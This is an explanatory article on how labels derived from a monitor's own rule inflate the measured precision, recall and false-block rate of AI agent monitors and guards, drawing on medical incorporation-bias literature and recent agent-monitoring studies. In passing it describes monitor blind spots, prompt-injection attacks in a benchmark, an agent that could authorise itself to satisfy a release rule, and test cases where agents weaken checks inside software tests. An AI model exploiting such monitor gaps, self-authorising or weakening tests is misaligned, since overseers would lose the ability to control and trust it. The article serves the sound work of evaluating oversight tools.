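# How Circular Labels Distort the Evaluation of AI Agent Monitors

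## How a monitor comes to be graded by its own rule

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of calls to tools, such as a calculator, a command line or a web search. Its trace is the record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. Developers often attach a monitor, a program that reads the trace and flags some actions or whole runs. A guard is a monitor that can also stop an action before it takes effect. Many monitors apply a rule, an exact test such as "the same call was made three times" or "the text contains this phrase".

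The monitor's rule stands in for a target behaviour that the developer wants to catch, such as unproductive looping or an unauthorised action. The target behaviour is usually harder to write down than the rule. To measure how well the monitor catches it, an evaluator compares the monitor's flags with labels, which are verdicts on actions or runs that the evaluator takes as correct. A label is circular if the monitor's rule wholly or partly produced it, and independent if whoever assigned it used neither the rule nor the monitor's output.

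Suppose an agent sends the same multiplication to a calculator in three consecutive turns. Rules described in two 2026 papers would label this event in opposite ways. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government AI institutes from Singapore, the United Kingdom and other countries ran together. It defines a "repetitive action" as the same tool call with the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns, which "means that the agent is stuck in a persistent logic loop". *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audited a detector that counts a repeated calculator expression as the agent re-checking its work, and found that it gave looping agents credit for verification.

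The exercise applied its rule to two agents attempting capture-the-flag puzzles, security tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden string. The rule matched 12.4% of the samples from one agent, "Model F", and 28.9% of those from the other, "Model E". In one printed example, an agent submitted the command HEAD NORTH to a terminal session three times. If the terminal was running a text game, those could have been three moves across a map. The percentages give the exact share of samples that contain the pattern. They give the share in which the agent was stuck only if the agent was stuck in every matching sample, which the rule cannot establish.

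### Precision, recall and the false-block rate

Once the labels exist, every action falls into one of four cells.

| | Label: target behaviour | Label: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the action | *a* (correct flag) | *b* (false alarm) |
| Monitor lets it pass | *c* (miss) | *d* (correct pass) |

Precision is the share of flagged actions that are labeled positive, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Recall is the share of actions labeled positive that the monitor flags, *a*/(*a* + *c*). When the monitor is a guard and a flag stops the action, each action in cell *b* is a false block. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that the guard stops, *b*/(*b* + *d*).

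In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations with a false-block rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in tool results tries to redirect the agent, it flagged 54% of the attacks with a false-block rate of 10%. Precision depends on how common violations are as well as on these two rates. With recall *R*, false-block rate *B* and a share π of violations among all actions, precision is π*R*/(π*R* + (1 − π)*B*). *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) works out this dependence for datasets built by rule. With 85% recall and a 9% false-block rate, precision is about 51% if one action in ten is a violation and about 9% if one in a hundred is.

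The monitor's output determines an action's row, and the label determines its column. Any flaw in the labels therefore carries over to all three measures.

### Identical repeats and keyword matches

Most rules for agent monitors fall into two families. The first detects identical repeated tool calls. The program joins the tool's name to its arguments, hashes the text into a short fingerprint, and counts how often each fingerprint appears. Identical calls produce identical fingerprints, so counting repeats doesn't require understanding the task.

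The test is common, but the threshold varies. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode asks the user what to do after three consecutive identical calls, while Gemini CLI aborts the loop after five. Hermes warns after two identical failures, and its hard stop, set at eight, is off by default. Claude Code, Codex and Pi have no such detector. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explains why a team would add one. Agents kept repeating the same call, such as trying to read a file that did not exist, and the older safeguards reacted only after many more steps.

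A rule that hashes only a call's name and arguments can't distinguish a repeat that returns the same result from one that returns a different result. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on a set of tool-use tasks called CodeGym. When the agent could see its full history, 6.6% of its actions repeated an earlier call and got the same result, and 8.9% repeated an earlier call and got a different one. A different result doesn't prove progress, however, since tasks with repeats of that kind had twice the odds of failing. Some guards do check results. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* warns on repeated calls, but its general repeat detector blocks them only when the outcomes are also identical.

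Keyword rules search the trace for listed words or phrases. The joint exercise used one to find "VM bugs", failures of the machine the agent works on, by searching for phrases such as "Internal Server Error" and "Timeout". The rule matched 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's. But "Timeout" can also appear because the agent wrote a program that ran too long, which is not a machine failure. Keyword rules can also match part of a longer word with a different meaning. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of a Chinese-language rule for "human" (人工), in which 87% of the hits were really the first half of "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

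Keyword rules also serve as labels. *REFLECTOR* (2026) criticises earlier safety work that looked for stock openings such as "Sorry, I can't" to decide whether a model had refused a harmful request. A model that answered "I think it's illegal to do so" had also refused, but that phrase was not on the list, so the evaluation counted the attack as successful.

### The same test on both sides

zeptoclaw, an open-source AI assistant, contains a loop guard that shows how the circle closes. The guard hashes the tool name and arguments, keeps a counter for each hash, warns at the third identical call and blocks at the fifth. The calls need not be consecutive. A second check also hashes the beginning of the result. There is a keyword rule in the same file: if a call contains "status", "poll", "wait" or one of a few similar strings, the call limits triple, because checking repeatedly on a running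 job is normal. (The match is on fragments here too, so a search through source code for "await" gets the looser limits.)

DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection* is an evaluation metric, a program that scores finished traces. For part of the score, it hashes each tool name with its sorted arguments and counts identical calls anywhere in the trace. Three identical calls, which the documentation describes as a mild repetition loop, lower that part of the score from 1.0 to 0.5, and six lower it to zero.

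Suppose a developer grades the guard with the metric. An agent is repairing a program, and it repeatedly edits a file and runs the tests with the same command. At the third test run, the guard warns, the metric reports a repetition loop, and the developer enters a correct flag in cell *a*. At the fifth, the guard blocks the command and the developer enters a correct block, although the agent can no longer test its repair. Neither the guard nor the metric counts the edits between test runs, which made it sensible to run the tests again.

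The two programs differ in places. Suppose the agent runs "git status" four times to see what its edits have changed. The guard stays silent because its keyword list raises the limit for that command to nine. The metric has no such list, so it flags the trace. The developer then records a miss, which lowers the guard's recall. The list is the guard's only provision for legitimate repetition, yet removing it would improve the score. Disagreement between the guard and the metric therefore measures differences in how they count rather than whether the agent was stuck.

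### Why evaluators use such labels

Rules are attractive mostly for practical reasons. DeepEval advertises its metric as free to run, finished in milliseconds and deterministic, so the same trace always gets the same score. An automated test that decides whether a new software version can ship needs that determinism. A rule can also be applied to every trace, including those nobody will read. *Prevalence Determines Precision* describes the same habit well beyond agents. When nobody is willing to label a million items by hand, someone writes a rule, and the items it accepts become the dataset.

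Human labels are expensive by comparison. *Failure as a Process* (2026) set out to annotate 1,794 traces of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. It judged manual annotation alone too costly, so it had a language model write a first draft of each annotation.

A better argument than cost is that repetition is associated with failure. Chen and colleagues found that, on average across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, against 33.4% of runs without one. A repeat is therefore a reasonable warning sign but a weak basis for a verdict. About four in ten of the looping runs succeeded, and a hard task may cause both the repetition and the failure. An evaluator also can't use a correlation across whole runs to determine which individual call a guard should have stopped.

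The people who build guards often seem more careful about what a rule match means than the evaluators who use the same match as a label. *CANDID* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen and uses a repeat rule only to pick out moments where repetition is plausible. A model then checks the task, the current screenshot and the recent steps before the system changes course. OpenCode leaves the decision to the user, and the OpenClaw documentation includes instructions for when "false positives occur".

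### Three degrees of dependence

In the simplest case, the monitor and the label use the same rule. Chen and colleagues tested a guard that refuses any call identical to an earlier one and returns the earlier result. They measure looping as the share of tasks in which an agent repeats a call and gets the same result, so the guard removes almost everything the measure can count. On runs with a compressed history, the guard cut the loop rate among executed calls from 57.3% to 5.7%. The agent's own behavior barely changed, and it still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the guard. It took 14.71 steps per task instead of 15.00 and solved 25.3% of tasks instead of 25.1%. Chen and colleagues report all of this, and their main comparison counts refused calls as loops, which gives the guard a loop rate of 46.7%.

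A monitor may also supply only part of a label, as one of several models that vote on it. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) excludes each model's own vote from the consensus used to score that model. This removes the direct overlap but not the errors the models share. When a test helps determine the labels used to score it, medical researchers call the problem incorporation bias, and psychologists call it criterion contamination.

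The label and the rule can also be dependent in a looser way, as different tests that share features. The joint exercise marked an agent's reasoning as stagnant when the word overlap between consecutive steps exceeded 75%, which happened in 3.6% of Model F's samples and 55.3% of Model E's. DeepEval has a similar check with a threshold of 0.85 and a somewhat different measure of similarity. An evaluator who graded one against the other would see some disagreement and might mistake it for independence, but both checks depend on wording. An agent that restates a failing plan in different words can go undetected by both, a limitation the DeepEval documentation acknowledges for its own check.

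A monitor and the labels used to grade it can share features even when nobody has written a labelling rule. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested whether deliberately crude rules could predict the labels in published test sets. In a public sample of traces from LinuxArena, simple features of vocabulary and length could separate honest runs from attacks. A monitor that responded only to length would look capable on that sample, even if the sample's makers had labelled the runs honestly.

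A human label can also depend on the monitor, if the labeller has seen the monitor's output. In another part of the joint exercise, two language models judged whether agents had behaved safely in tasks about fraud and leaked information. Human annotators then gave their own verdicts with the models' evaluations available for reference, and the models' scores were based on how often they disagreed with the humans. An annotator who has read a plausible verdict may adopt it, which would make the models look more accurate than they are. The reviewer in Adeniji and colleagues' audit could also see the automatic labels.

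An annotator can see a machine's verdict without making the label circular for every use. In *Failure as a Process*, annotators finalised every label after reading a model's draft, but the study did not grade that model as a monitor. The labels would be suspect if someone later used them to test a monitor that runs on the same model.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that sorts tools into classes by keywords in their names. The researchers checked the sorting against 54 tool names that they had labelled by hand without seeing any detection results. The keyword rule had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84, and it put 47 of the 54 tools in the right main class. It would have matched all 54 labels if they had been made from its own keywords.

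## What circular labels do to precision, recall and false blocks

A monitor that shares its rule with the labels gets a perfect score as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator marks an action as the target behaviour exactly when the rule matches it. Every action the monitor flags then carries a positive label, so there are no false alarms and cell *b* is zero. Every action it lets pass carries the label "legitimate", so there are no misses and cell *c* is zero too. Precision is *a*/(*a* + 0) = 1, recall is *a*/(*a* + 0) = 1, and the false-block rate is 0/(0 + *d*) = 0. The target behaviour appears nowhere in this calculation. A guard that blocked every call with an even number of characters would get the same three figures, provided the evaluator labelled the calls by counting characters. (The only exceptions are rules that flag nothing or everything, which make some of the ratios 0/0.)

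An invented example shows what the perfect score can hide. An agent system makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 200 are truly unproductive. A guard blocks 150 calls, including 90 of the 200 unproductive ones. The example also assumes that the independent labels in the table are accurate.

| | Circular labels | Independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks (*a*) | 150 | 90 |
| False blocks (*b*) | 0 | 60 |
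| Misses (*c*) | 0 | 110 |
| Correct passes (*d*) | 9,850 | 9,740 |
| Precision | 100% | 60% |
| Recall | 100% | 45% |
| False-block rate | 0% | 0.61% |

The guard made the same decisions in both columns. Under the circular labels, the 60 legitimate calls it stopped count as correct blocks, and the 110 unproductive calls it missed count as correct passes.

Even with good labels, the false-block rate depends on the denominator. The 60 false blocks are 0.61% of the 9,800 legitimate calls but 40% of the 150 blocks. The first figure measures how often the guard interrupts legitimate work, and the second measures how often its blocks are wrong. The circular labels also look better than they are because unproductive calls are rare. They agree with the independent labels on 9,830 of the 10,000 calls, so a spot check of 100 random calls would find about two errors on average.

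Circular labels also don't help the developer tune the guard. Suppose the developer lowers the repeat threshold, and the guard now blocks 400 calls, 120 of them truly unproductive. Measured against independent labels, recall would rise to 60%, precision would fall to 30%, and false blocks would rise from 60 to 280. Measured against the circular labels, recall and precision would stay at 100% and false blocks at zero.

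*Prevalence Determines Precision* gives a real example from finance. A detector scanned the prices of stock-index futures for sudden moves and recorded each one as a major economic announcement. Its detections were checked against the official announcement dates, which were not derived from prices. The detector was run on three sets of candidate dates. On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, it accepted 126 dates, all of them real announcements. On the first Fridays of each month, when the US government usually publishes employment figures, it accepted 122, of which 11 were false. On the sixth to sixteenth business days of each month, the window for inflation figures, it accepted 596, of which 487 (81.7%) were false. If the detector's own output had served as the label, its measured precision would have been 100% on all three sets. Even the true 100% precision on the Federal Reserve's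 calendar is weak evidence that the detector is accurate, because every date on that calendar had an announcement and a false detection was impossible.

### When the rule supplies only some of the labels

Evaluations often mix labels from several origins. Let *k* be the fraction of flagged actions that take their label from the rule, and *p* the monitor's true precision. The fraction *k* counts as correct automatically. Of the remaining 1 − *k*, a share *p* is correct, so

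reported precision = *k* + (1 − *k*)*p*.

With *k* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, reported precision is 0.8. In the 10,000-call example, 75 of the 150 blocks would count as correct without further inspection, and independent labellers would confirm 45 of the other 75. The evaluator would report 120 correct blocks and 30 false ones, half the true number.

Reported precision cannot fall below *k*. If the rule supplies 90% of the labels on flagged actions, a guard that was wrong on every block would still have a reported precision of 90%. An evaluator who knows *k* can solve the formula for *p*, but it's simpler to calculate precision without the rule's labels. Both approaches assume that the independently labelled blocks are representative of all blocks.

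True recall is 45%, but reported recall depends on the source of the labels for the calls that the guard let through. If all of those labels are independent, the evaluator finds all 110 misses and reports a recall of 120/230, or 52%. If the rule labels a random half of those calls, the evaluator finds only 55 of the misses and reports a recall of 120/175, or 69%.

An evaluator might try to save effort by sending a person only the cases where the monitor and an automatic label disagree. Medical statisticians call this discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, reports that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Suppose the guard and an automatic metric both count repeats, and the metric agrees with the guard on all 90 correct blocks and on 55 of the 60 false ones. The human reviewer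 sees only the five disputed blocks and correctly rejects them all. Reported precision is then 145/150, or 97%, while true precision is 90/150, or 60%, because the reviewer never sees the 55 errors that the two programs share.

### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers have long dealt with incorporation bias, in which a test helps to set its own labels. They call the test under study the index test and whatever they compare it with the reference standard. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, illustrates the bias with a study of whether a hand x-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery. The reference standard is whether the patient had surgery. But the surgeons used the x-ray to decide whether to operate, so it influenced the outcome it was supposed to predict.

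US police use a procedure to identify drivers impaired by drugs, and Kane reviewed the three studies that American courts commonly hear as evidence that it is accurate. After a driver fails a roadside sobriety test, a specially trained officer examines and questions the driver and names a category of drug. A laboratory may test blood or urine to confirm that a drug is in the body, but traces can remain for hours or days after any effect on driving has ended. None of the studies measured driving or impairment directly. They classed drivers as impaired because the drivers had failed the sobriety test, which was part of the procedure under study, so that test served as both index test and reference standard. None of them accounted for how often sober people fail it.

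One of the three studies also reported that when specialist officers said a driver had taken drugs, they were right 94% of the time. Its sample was 173 arrested drivers whom other officers had picked out as apparently drugged, and 94% of them had drugs in their blood. The specialists concluded that all 173 had taken drugs. Kane points out that a coin toss would have reached the same precision. An agent monitor's precision can be inflated in a similar way if the evaluator collects the test traces by searching for behaviour that already looks suspicious.

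Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, write that incorporation bias inflates estimates of both sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). Their example is a study of scans for detecting failure in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from around the brain. The reference standard was the decision to operate on the shunt, made by surgeons who had seen the scans. Pavlou and colleagues still consider the design reasonable because no independent standard was available.

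The size of the bias in practice is less clear. *Bias in the physical examination of patients with lumbar radiculopathy*, a study of back patients that used the clinician's final diagnosis as its standard, cites an earlier systematic review that found no significant effect of incorporation bias. That is compatible with the arithmetic above, because a clinician weighs many findings and any single test may have little influence on the diagnosis. When a repeat counter is evaluated against labels that also come from a repeat counter, the labels depend on no other evidence.

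### Errors that the monitor and the labels share

Labels can also favour a monitor that contributed nothing to them, if both go wrong on the same cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with invented figures. A new typhoid test detects 80% of true cases. The reference is a blood culture that detects 50% of them and never gives a false positive. If the two tests miss patients independently, 40% of true cases are positive on both, and the new test's measured sensitivity is 0.40/0.50, or the correct 80%. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, 48% of true cases are positive on both. Measured sensitivity rises to 0.48/0.50, or 96%, although the new test still detects only 80% of true cases.

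The same example shows why labels shouldn't be judged by whether the results look plausible. Storey and colleagues also compared the new test with a second reference that errs in both directions. When the errors were independent, measured sensitivity was 51%, compared with a true value of 80%. When the errors had a correlation of 0.7, measured sensitivity was 78.6%, close to the true value, because the shared errors happened to offset the reference's own. Measured specificity, however, was 98.3%, compared with a true value of 90%. Storey and colleagues advise researchers who combine several tests into one reference to leave out any new test that they may later want to evaluate against it.

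A comparison between two tests is least reliable when the reference resembles only one of them. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated such comparisons with an imperfect reference. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Odds ratios, however, were biased even when the errors were uncorrelated. Comparing a repeat counter with a monitor that reads the whole task, using labels from another repeat counter, creates the conditions for strong bias.

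*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth, and found that shared errors were the main difficulty in dental imaging. In 33 of the studies, the label was a person's reading of the same image that the system received, and in one more the origin of the label was unclear. The review found no study in which the system's output had entered the label, so this was not incorporation bias in the strict sense. But neither the person nor the system can see a lesion that doesn't show up in the image. Preventing these shared errors requires a label based on information that the system did not use, because hiding the system's output from the labeller prevents only incorporation bias.

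For an agent monitor, that means a human label isn't necessarily safe. A person who sees only a list of tool names and arguments will have trouble recognising that a file changed between two identical test runs, and the guard that counts calls misses the same change.

The dental review gives two sensitivity figures for one family of commercial software. Sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against two people who read the same 20 images as the software. It was 47.9% on 334 other images, when measured against three-dimensional scans that specialists had read without knowing the software's results. The two studies differed in patients and design as well as in labels, so Alkhattab and Bokhary offer the contrast as an illustration and don't attribute the whole gap to the labels.

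They also separate three properties of a reference standard that are easy to confuse. Independence means that whoever set the label had no access to the data the test used. Accuracy is how closely the label matches the condition it is meant to record. Construct validity means that this condition is the one the developer claims to detect. For example, a dark area on a dental x-ray can have causes other than the inflammation the systems are meant to find.

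Independent labels can be so inaccurate that a guard scores far lower than it should. In the 10,000-call example, a labeller with no knowledge of the guard might wrongly mark 5% of legitimate calls as unproductive and miss 10% of the unproductive ones. That labeller would mark 84 of the 150 blocked calls as unproductive, so reported precision would be 56%, close to the true 60%. But the labeller would also mark 586 of the passed calls as unproductive, most of them wrongly, so reported recall would be 84/670, or about 13%, when the true figure is 45%.

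Construct validity can fail even when the labels are independent and accurate. Suppose a labeller records, without error, whether each call returned new information. An agent that checks on a long-running job will get "still running" many times, and each check may be sensible. A developer who used those labels to measure unproductive looping would count the checks as loops.

These distinctions also explain why no standard discount can correct a circular score. Reported sensitivity tends to be too low when the monitor's errors are independent of the label's, and it is too high when the monitor imitates the label. Alkhattab and Bokhary consider a system with 90% sensitivity measured against human readers who detect only 27% of lesions. They calculate that if the system only reproduced those readings, it would detect about 26% of lesions. A system that found lesions the readers had missed would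 do better, but data labelled only by the readers cannot distinguish the two systems.

### A perfect ranking of the wrong label

Many monitors give each action a score, such as the number of repeats or the overlap between two texts, and let the developer choose a threshold. Evaluators often summarise such a monitor's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means an exactly reversed ranking. For a monitor that only answers yes or no, AUC equals (1 + recall − false-block rate)/2. The guard in the 10,000-call example therefore has an AUC of 1 on its own labels and 0.72 on independent ones.

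In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) asks how far apart two such figures can be. His experiments concern a guard that compares texts passed between agents, but his mathematical argument is general. He calls the problem criterion contamination, a term from psychology. One precedent he cites, *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), examined language models that score depression from a patient's words. When those words come from the diagnostic interview that determined the patient's depression score, the model's score and the interview score agree more closely than they should. According to Xiao's summary, models given that interview did better than models given a life-history interview, but the advantage did not carry over to a separate questionnaire that the patients filled in themselves.

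Xiao's definition has three conditions: the evaluation uses a proxy label in place of the target behaviour; some surface feature that drives the detector's score, such as word overlap, is positively correlated with the proxy label; and the proxy and the target disagree on at least some items. The definition does not require the proxy to make the detector look better than it is, so whether it does, and by how much, is a separate question.

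His proof builds a case where the detector is perfect on the proxy but can have any AUC on the target. Each item receives a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its proxy label is positive when the score is above one half. Every proxy-positive item therefore outscores every proxy-negative one, so the AUC on the proxy is 1.

Xiao makes the target labels by picking a number *q* that is at least 0 and less than 1. Each item keeps its proxy label with probability *q* and otherwise gets the opposite label, regardless of its score. Among target positives, a share *q* comes from the upper half of the scores and 1 − *q* from the lower half. Among target negatives, the shares are reversed.

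Now draw one positive and one negative item at random. With probability *q*², the positive comes from the upper half and the negative from the lower, and the detector ranks them correctly. With probability (1 − *q*)², it is the other way round, and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining cases, which have probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), both items come from the same half and the detector is right half the time. Adding up the correct rankings gives

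AUC on the target = *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*.

With *q* = 0.6, the AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. With *q* = 0, every target label is the opposite of the proxy label, so the detector's AUC falls from 1 on the proxy to 0 on the target. The remaining value, an AUC of 1, needs a different target, because keeping every proxy label would leave no disagreement, and the definition requires some. Xiao makes the target positive when the score is above three quarters. The detector still ranks every positive above every negative, although a quarter of the labels differ from the proxy's.

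The scores and proxy labels stay the same throughout, so an evaluator who has only those can't put a lower limit above zero on the detector's AUC for the target behaviour.

This result shows which gaps are possible, but not which are typical. Real target labels don't come from coin flips that ignore the score. Chen and colleagues found that runs with loops failed considerably more often than runs without them, so it would be surprising if a repeat counter ranked unproductive calls exactly backwards. Xiao states that additional knowledge can restore a guarantee. Suppose the score distributions of target-positive and proxy-positive items differ by at most ε₊, and those of the negatives by at most ε₋, measured as the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of scores. Then the two AUCs differ by at most ε₊ + ε₋. But to check that condition, an evaluator needs target labels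 for at least a sample of the items, and can use those labels to estimate the detector's AUC on the target directly.

### Identical transcripts that need different verdicts

Xiao's other theoretical argument concerns actions that are wrong only because someone has forbidden them. An agent that sends a customer's phone number to a colleague may be doing its job or breaking a privacy rule, depending on the organisation's policy. If the monitor's input doesn't include the policy, it is the same in both cases. A monitor that always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong in one of them, and a monitor that answers at random will be right half the time on average.

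To illustrate this, Xiao built 64 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same task, retrieved contact details and proposed reply, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one and denied it in the other. Giving the same answer every time was right in 64 of the 128 cases, while a program that checked the policy was right in all 128. The pairs don't show how often real monitors encounter such cases, and the difficulty disappears once the policy is part of the input.

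Like a monitor, a labeller who reads only the transcript can't tell the two cases in such a pair apart. Half of the labeller's labels would be wrong, even though they would be fully independent of the monitor's rule. To label a target behaviour such as unauthorised action, the labeller needs to know what the agent had permission to do as well as what it did.

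## What tests against the monitor's own rule can show

A monitor is certain to score perfectly against its own rule only if its code applies the rule correctly, and code often doesn't. Suppose a guard should warn at the third identical call. It hashes each call's name and arguments, but the programmer forgot to sort the arguments first. An agent then requests the same lines of the same file three times, twice giving the path first and once giving the line numbers first. The guard counts two calls of one kind and one of another, so it doesn't warn. A tester who runs the guard on those three calls and checks for a warning will find the bug without having to judge whether the agent was stuck.

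Such a test checks conformance, which is whether a program does what its specification says. It does not check validity, which is whether the specification describes the behaviour the developer wants to catch. A conformance test needs expected answers that do not come from the program being tested. If the tester had produced them with the guard's own hashing function, the missing sort would have affected both the expected answers and the guard's results, and the guard would have passed. Testers therefore write the answers by hand or get them from a separately written program.

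In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) keep the two questions apart by testing in stages. Their program filters requests and responses between an agent and its tools according to a policy. They check its output against expectations written by people, and they deliberately break the code to see whether the tests fail. They run a benchmark with real models only after the program passes. In the main comparison, the share of trials with a leak or a forbidden action fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although more tasks ended both safely and usefully. Conformance tests could not have revealed the drop in fulfilled tasks, because a program that correctly enforces an overly strict policy passes them all. Millstone and colleagues leave a human to choose the right policy.

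### Agreement between separate programs

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested a monitor for an agent that plans medical evacuation flights in simulated military missions. Some of its rules concern the order and timing of events. For example, a flight needs clearance before launch, and an urgent casualty must leave within an hour. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own monitor for these rules, then translated the rules into formulas for MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against statements about time. On 18 traces with 32 time points, their monitor and MonPoly flagged the same six points.

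This is good evidence that the monitor applies those rules correctly to those traces. The evidence is weaker for rules that the traces never broke. Two of the six formulas check for a launch without clearance or without launch authority. No trace contained such a launch, so neither formula fired, and a faulty version that could never fire would have agreed just as well.

Kekatos and colleagues also tried a different engine, DejaVu, which flagged five of the six points. The form of DejaVu they used can't express time limits, so they gave it a version of the rules without any. As a result, it missed an urgent flight that had its clearances but left too late. Its output was still correct under the rules it was given.

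The comparison with MonPoly also missed a bug. Before an agent shares casualty records with a partner, someone must authorise the release. The monitor looked up that authorisation under one name when the agent opened a data channel and under another when the agent sent a record directly. The hand-written attack had no authorisation, so both lookups failed and the inconsistency did not show. Kekatos and colleagues found it when they generated random variations of the missions, including legitimate ones with authorisation. The monitor refused all 33 legitimate variants that opened such a channel. Fixing the bug did not change the monitor's agreement with MonPoly.

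Another fault was in the policy. The agent could use the tool that grants release authority, so it could satisfy the release rule by authorising itself. A second engine with the same rule would have accepted this too. Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule so that only authority from someone other than the agent counts. They also describe the one-hour limit and the other thresholds as adjustable settings, which they have not validated against military doctrine.

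Larger agreement tests have the same limit. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, wrote rules based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Their monitor's verdicts matched MonPoly's on all 400 traces and those of a version in another policy language on all 720. To count successful attacks, they wrote a separate program that doesn't call the monitor's rules. But for consent, both this program and the monitor look for a marketing call with no earlier record of marketing consent. The separate code therefore protects against programming errors but not against a misreading of the law. Kahani and colleagues say that the monitor's 0% attack success rate follows by construction when the monitor receives perfect information about the data in each call.

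Kahani and colleagues then gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles, without either program's rules, and asked it to label the transcripts. On 251 violations, it agreed with their attack-counting program 88% of the time overall and 71% on consent. They attribute the gap on consent to real ambiguity about when the law requires it. A language model is no authority on the GDPR, so the 12% disagreement isn't an error rate for the rules. But nothing in the 400 matching traces had indicated that anyone might read the law differently.

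A proof can establish more firmly than any number of traces that a monitor follows its own rule. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) studied faults that arise when agents share a memory. In one such fault, an agent reads a value, spends several seconds composing an action, and acts on the old value after another agent has changed it. Khan used proof-checking software to show that the detector flags exactly the histories that fit the fault's formal definition. But the definition compares recorded values and, as Khan acknowledges, does not capture whether the agent would have acted differently with the new value. The proof therefore does not show how many flags concern changes that would not have affected the agent's action.

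### The circularity in *Trust Is Not a Score*

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes that an agent should act only if it passes every one of a set of mandatory checks, called gates. The main experiment, on a coding agent that tries to write files, compares the gates with a rule that adds up weighted warning signals and refuses the action when the sum reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii acknowledges the circularity: the program under test implements the gates the paper proposes, and "no independent oracle defines the right gates".

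The experiment can still compare the two decision rules, because that comparison doesn't require correct labels. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, no single signal is enough for a refusal. The weighted sum let through 56 of the 63 cases that called for a block. With yes-or-no signals and a threshold no higher than the smallest weight, any one signal is enough, so the sum always makes the same decision as the gates. This is true whether or not the gates are the right ones.

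On the first run, the gates let through 7 of 24 cases that should have gone to a human reviewer. Zabolotnii changed the guard, and on the second run they let through none. A language model from another company then wrote new cases from the policy and a public description of the gates, without seeing the code or the earlier cases. The gates let through 35 of its 79 harmful cases. Zabolotnii traced two of these to the test setup and set aside 17 as outside what the detectors were supposed to catch, which left 16 misses among 62 cases. Zabolotnii concludes that the earlier zeros "measure the gate's own vocabulary, not its coverage".

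Both fractions are useful, but they measure different things. Eleven of the 17 excluded cases contained placeholder passwords, which arguably weren't harmful. The other six weakened the checks inside a software test. The detector's specification did not cover that, so it makes sense to exclude them when measuring conformance. But a developer who wants agents to leave the tests intact would count them as misses.

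Zabolotnii also wrote 18 short traces by hand to test how permissions change over time, each with the expected decision attached. In some, a reviewer approves an action and the agent then alters it, so the approval should lapse. The full program matched all 18 decisions. A version that kept no state between steps matched 12, one that accepted outdated approvals matched 13, and one that treated a reviewer as always available matched 16. The traces can therefore detect the loss of each feature, as a conformance suite should. Zabolotnii calls the result a consistency check, not a measured reliability rate.

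In another test, a language model wrote 24 episodes about merging code into a protected branch, with 72 attempted actions. Two separate sessions of another model labelled each attempt without seeing any program's output. Both sessions, Zabolotnii's program and a separately written competitor agreed on all 72 labels. But the labelling sessions had received the policy and applied it. If the policy required review for harmless merges, the correct label for them would be "review". The labels therefore still depend on the rule, though not on the code, and remain circular. The model that Kahani and colleagues used worked from the law rather than the monitor's rules, so its labels could differ from what those rules required.

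### AgentTrust's precautions

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) calls an evaluation "self-refereeing" when the same people develop the system and its benchmark. The paper's guard, also called AgentTrust, checks each proposed action against 170 rules and allows it, warns, blocks it or asks for review. Its verdict matches the label in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang used during development. As precautions against self-refereeing, Yang keeps some rules in a separate file, adds another set of scenarios and publishes all the data.

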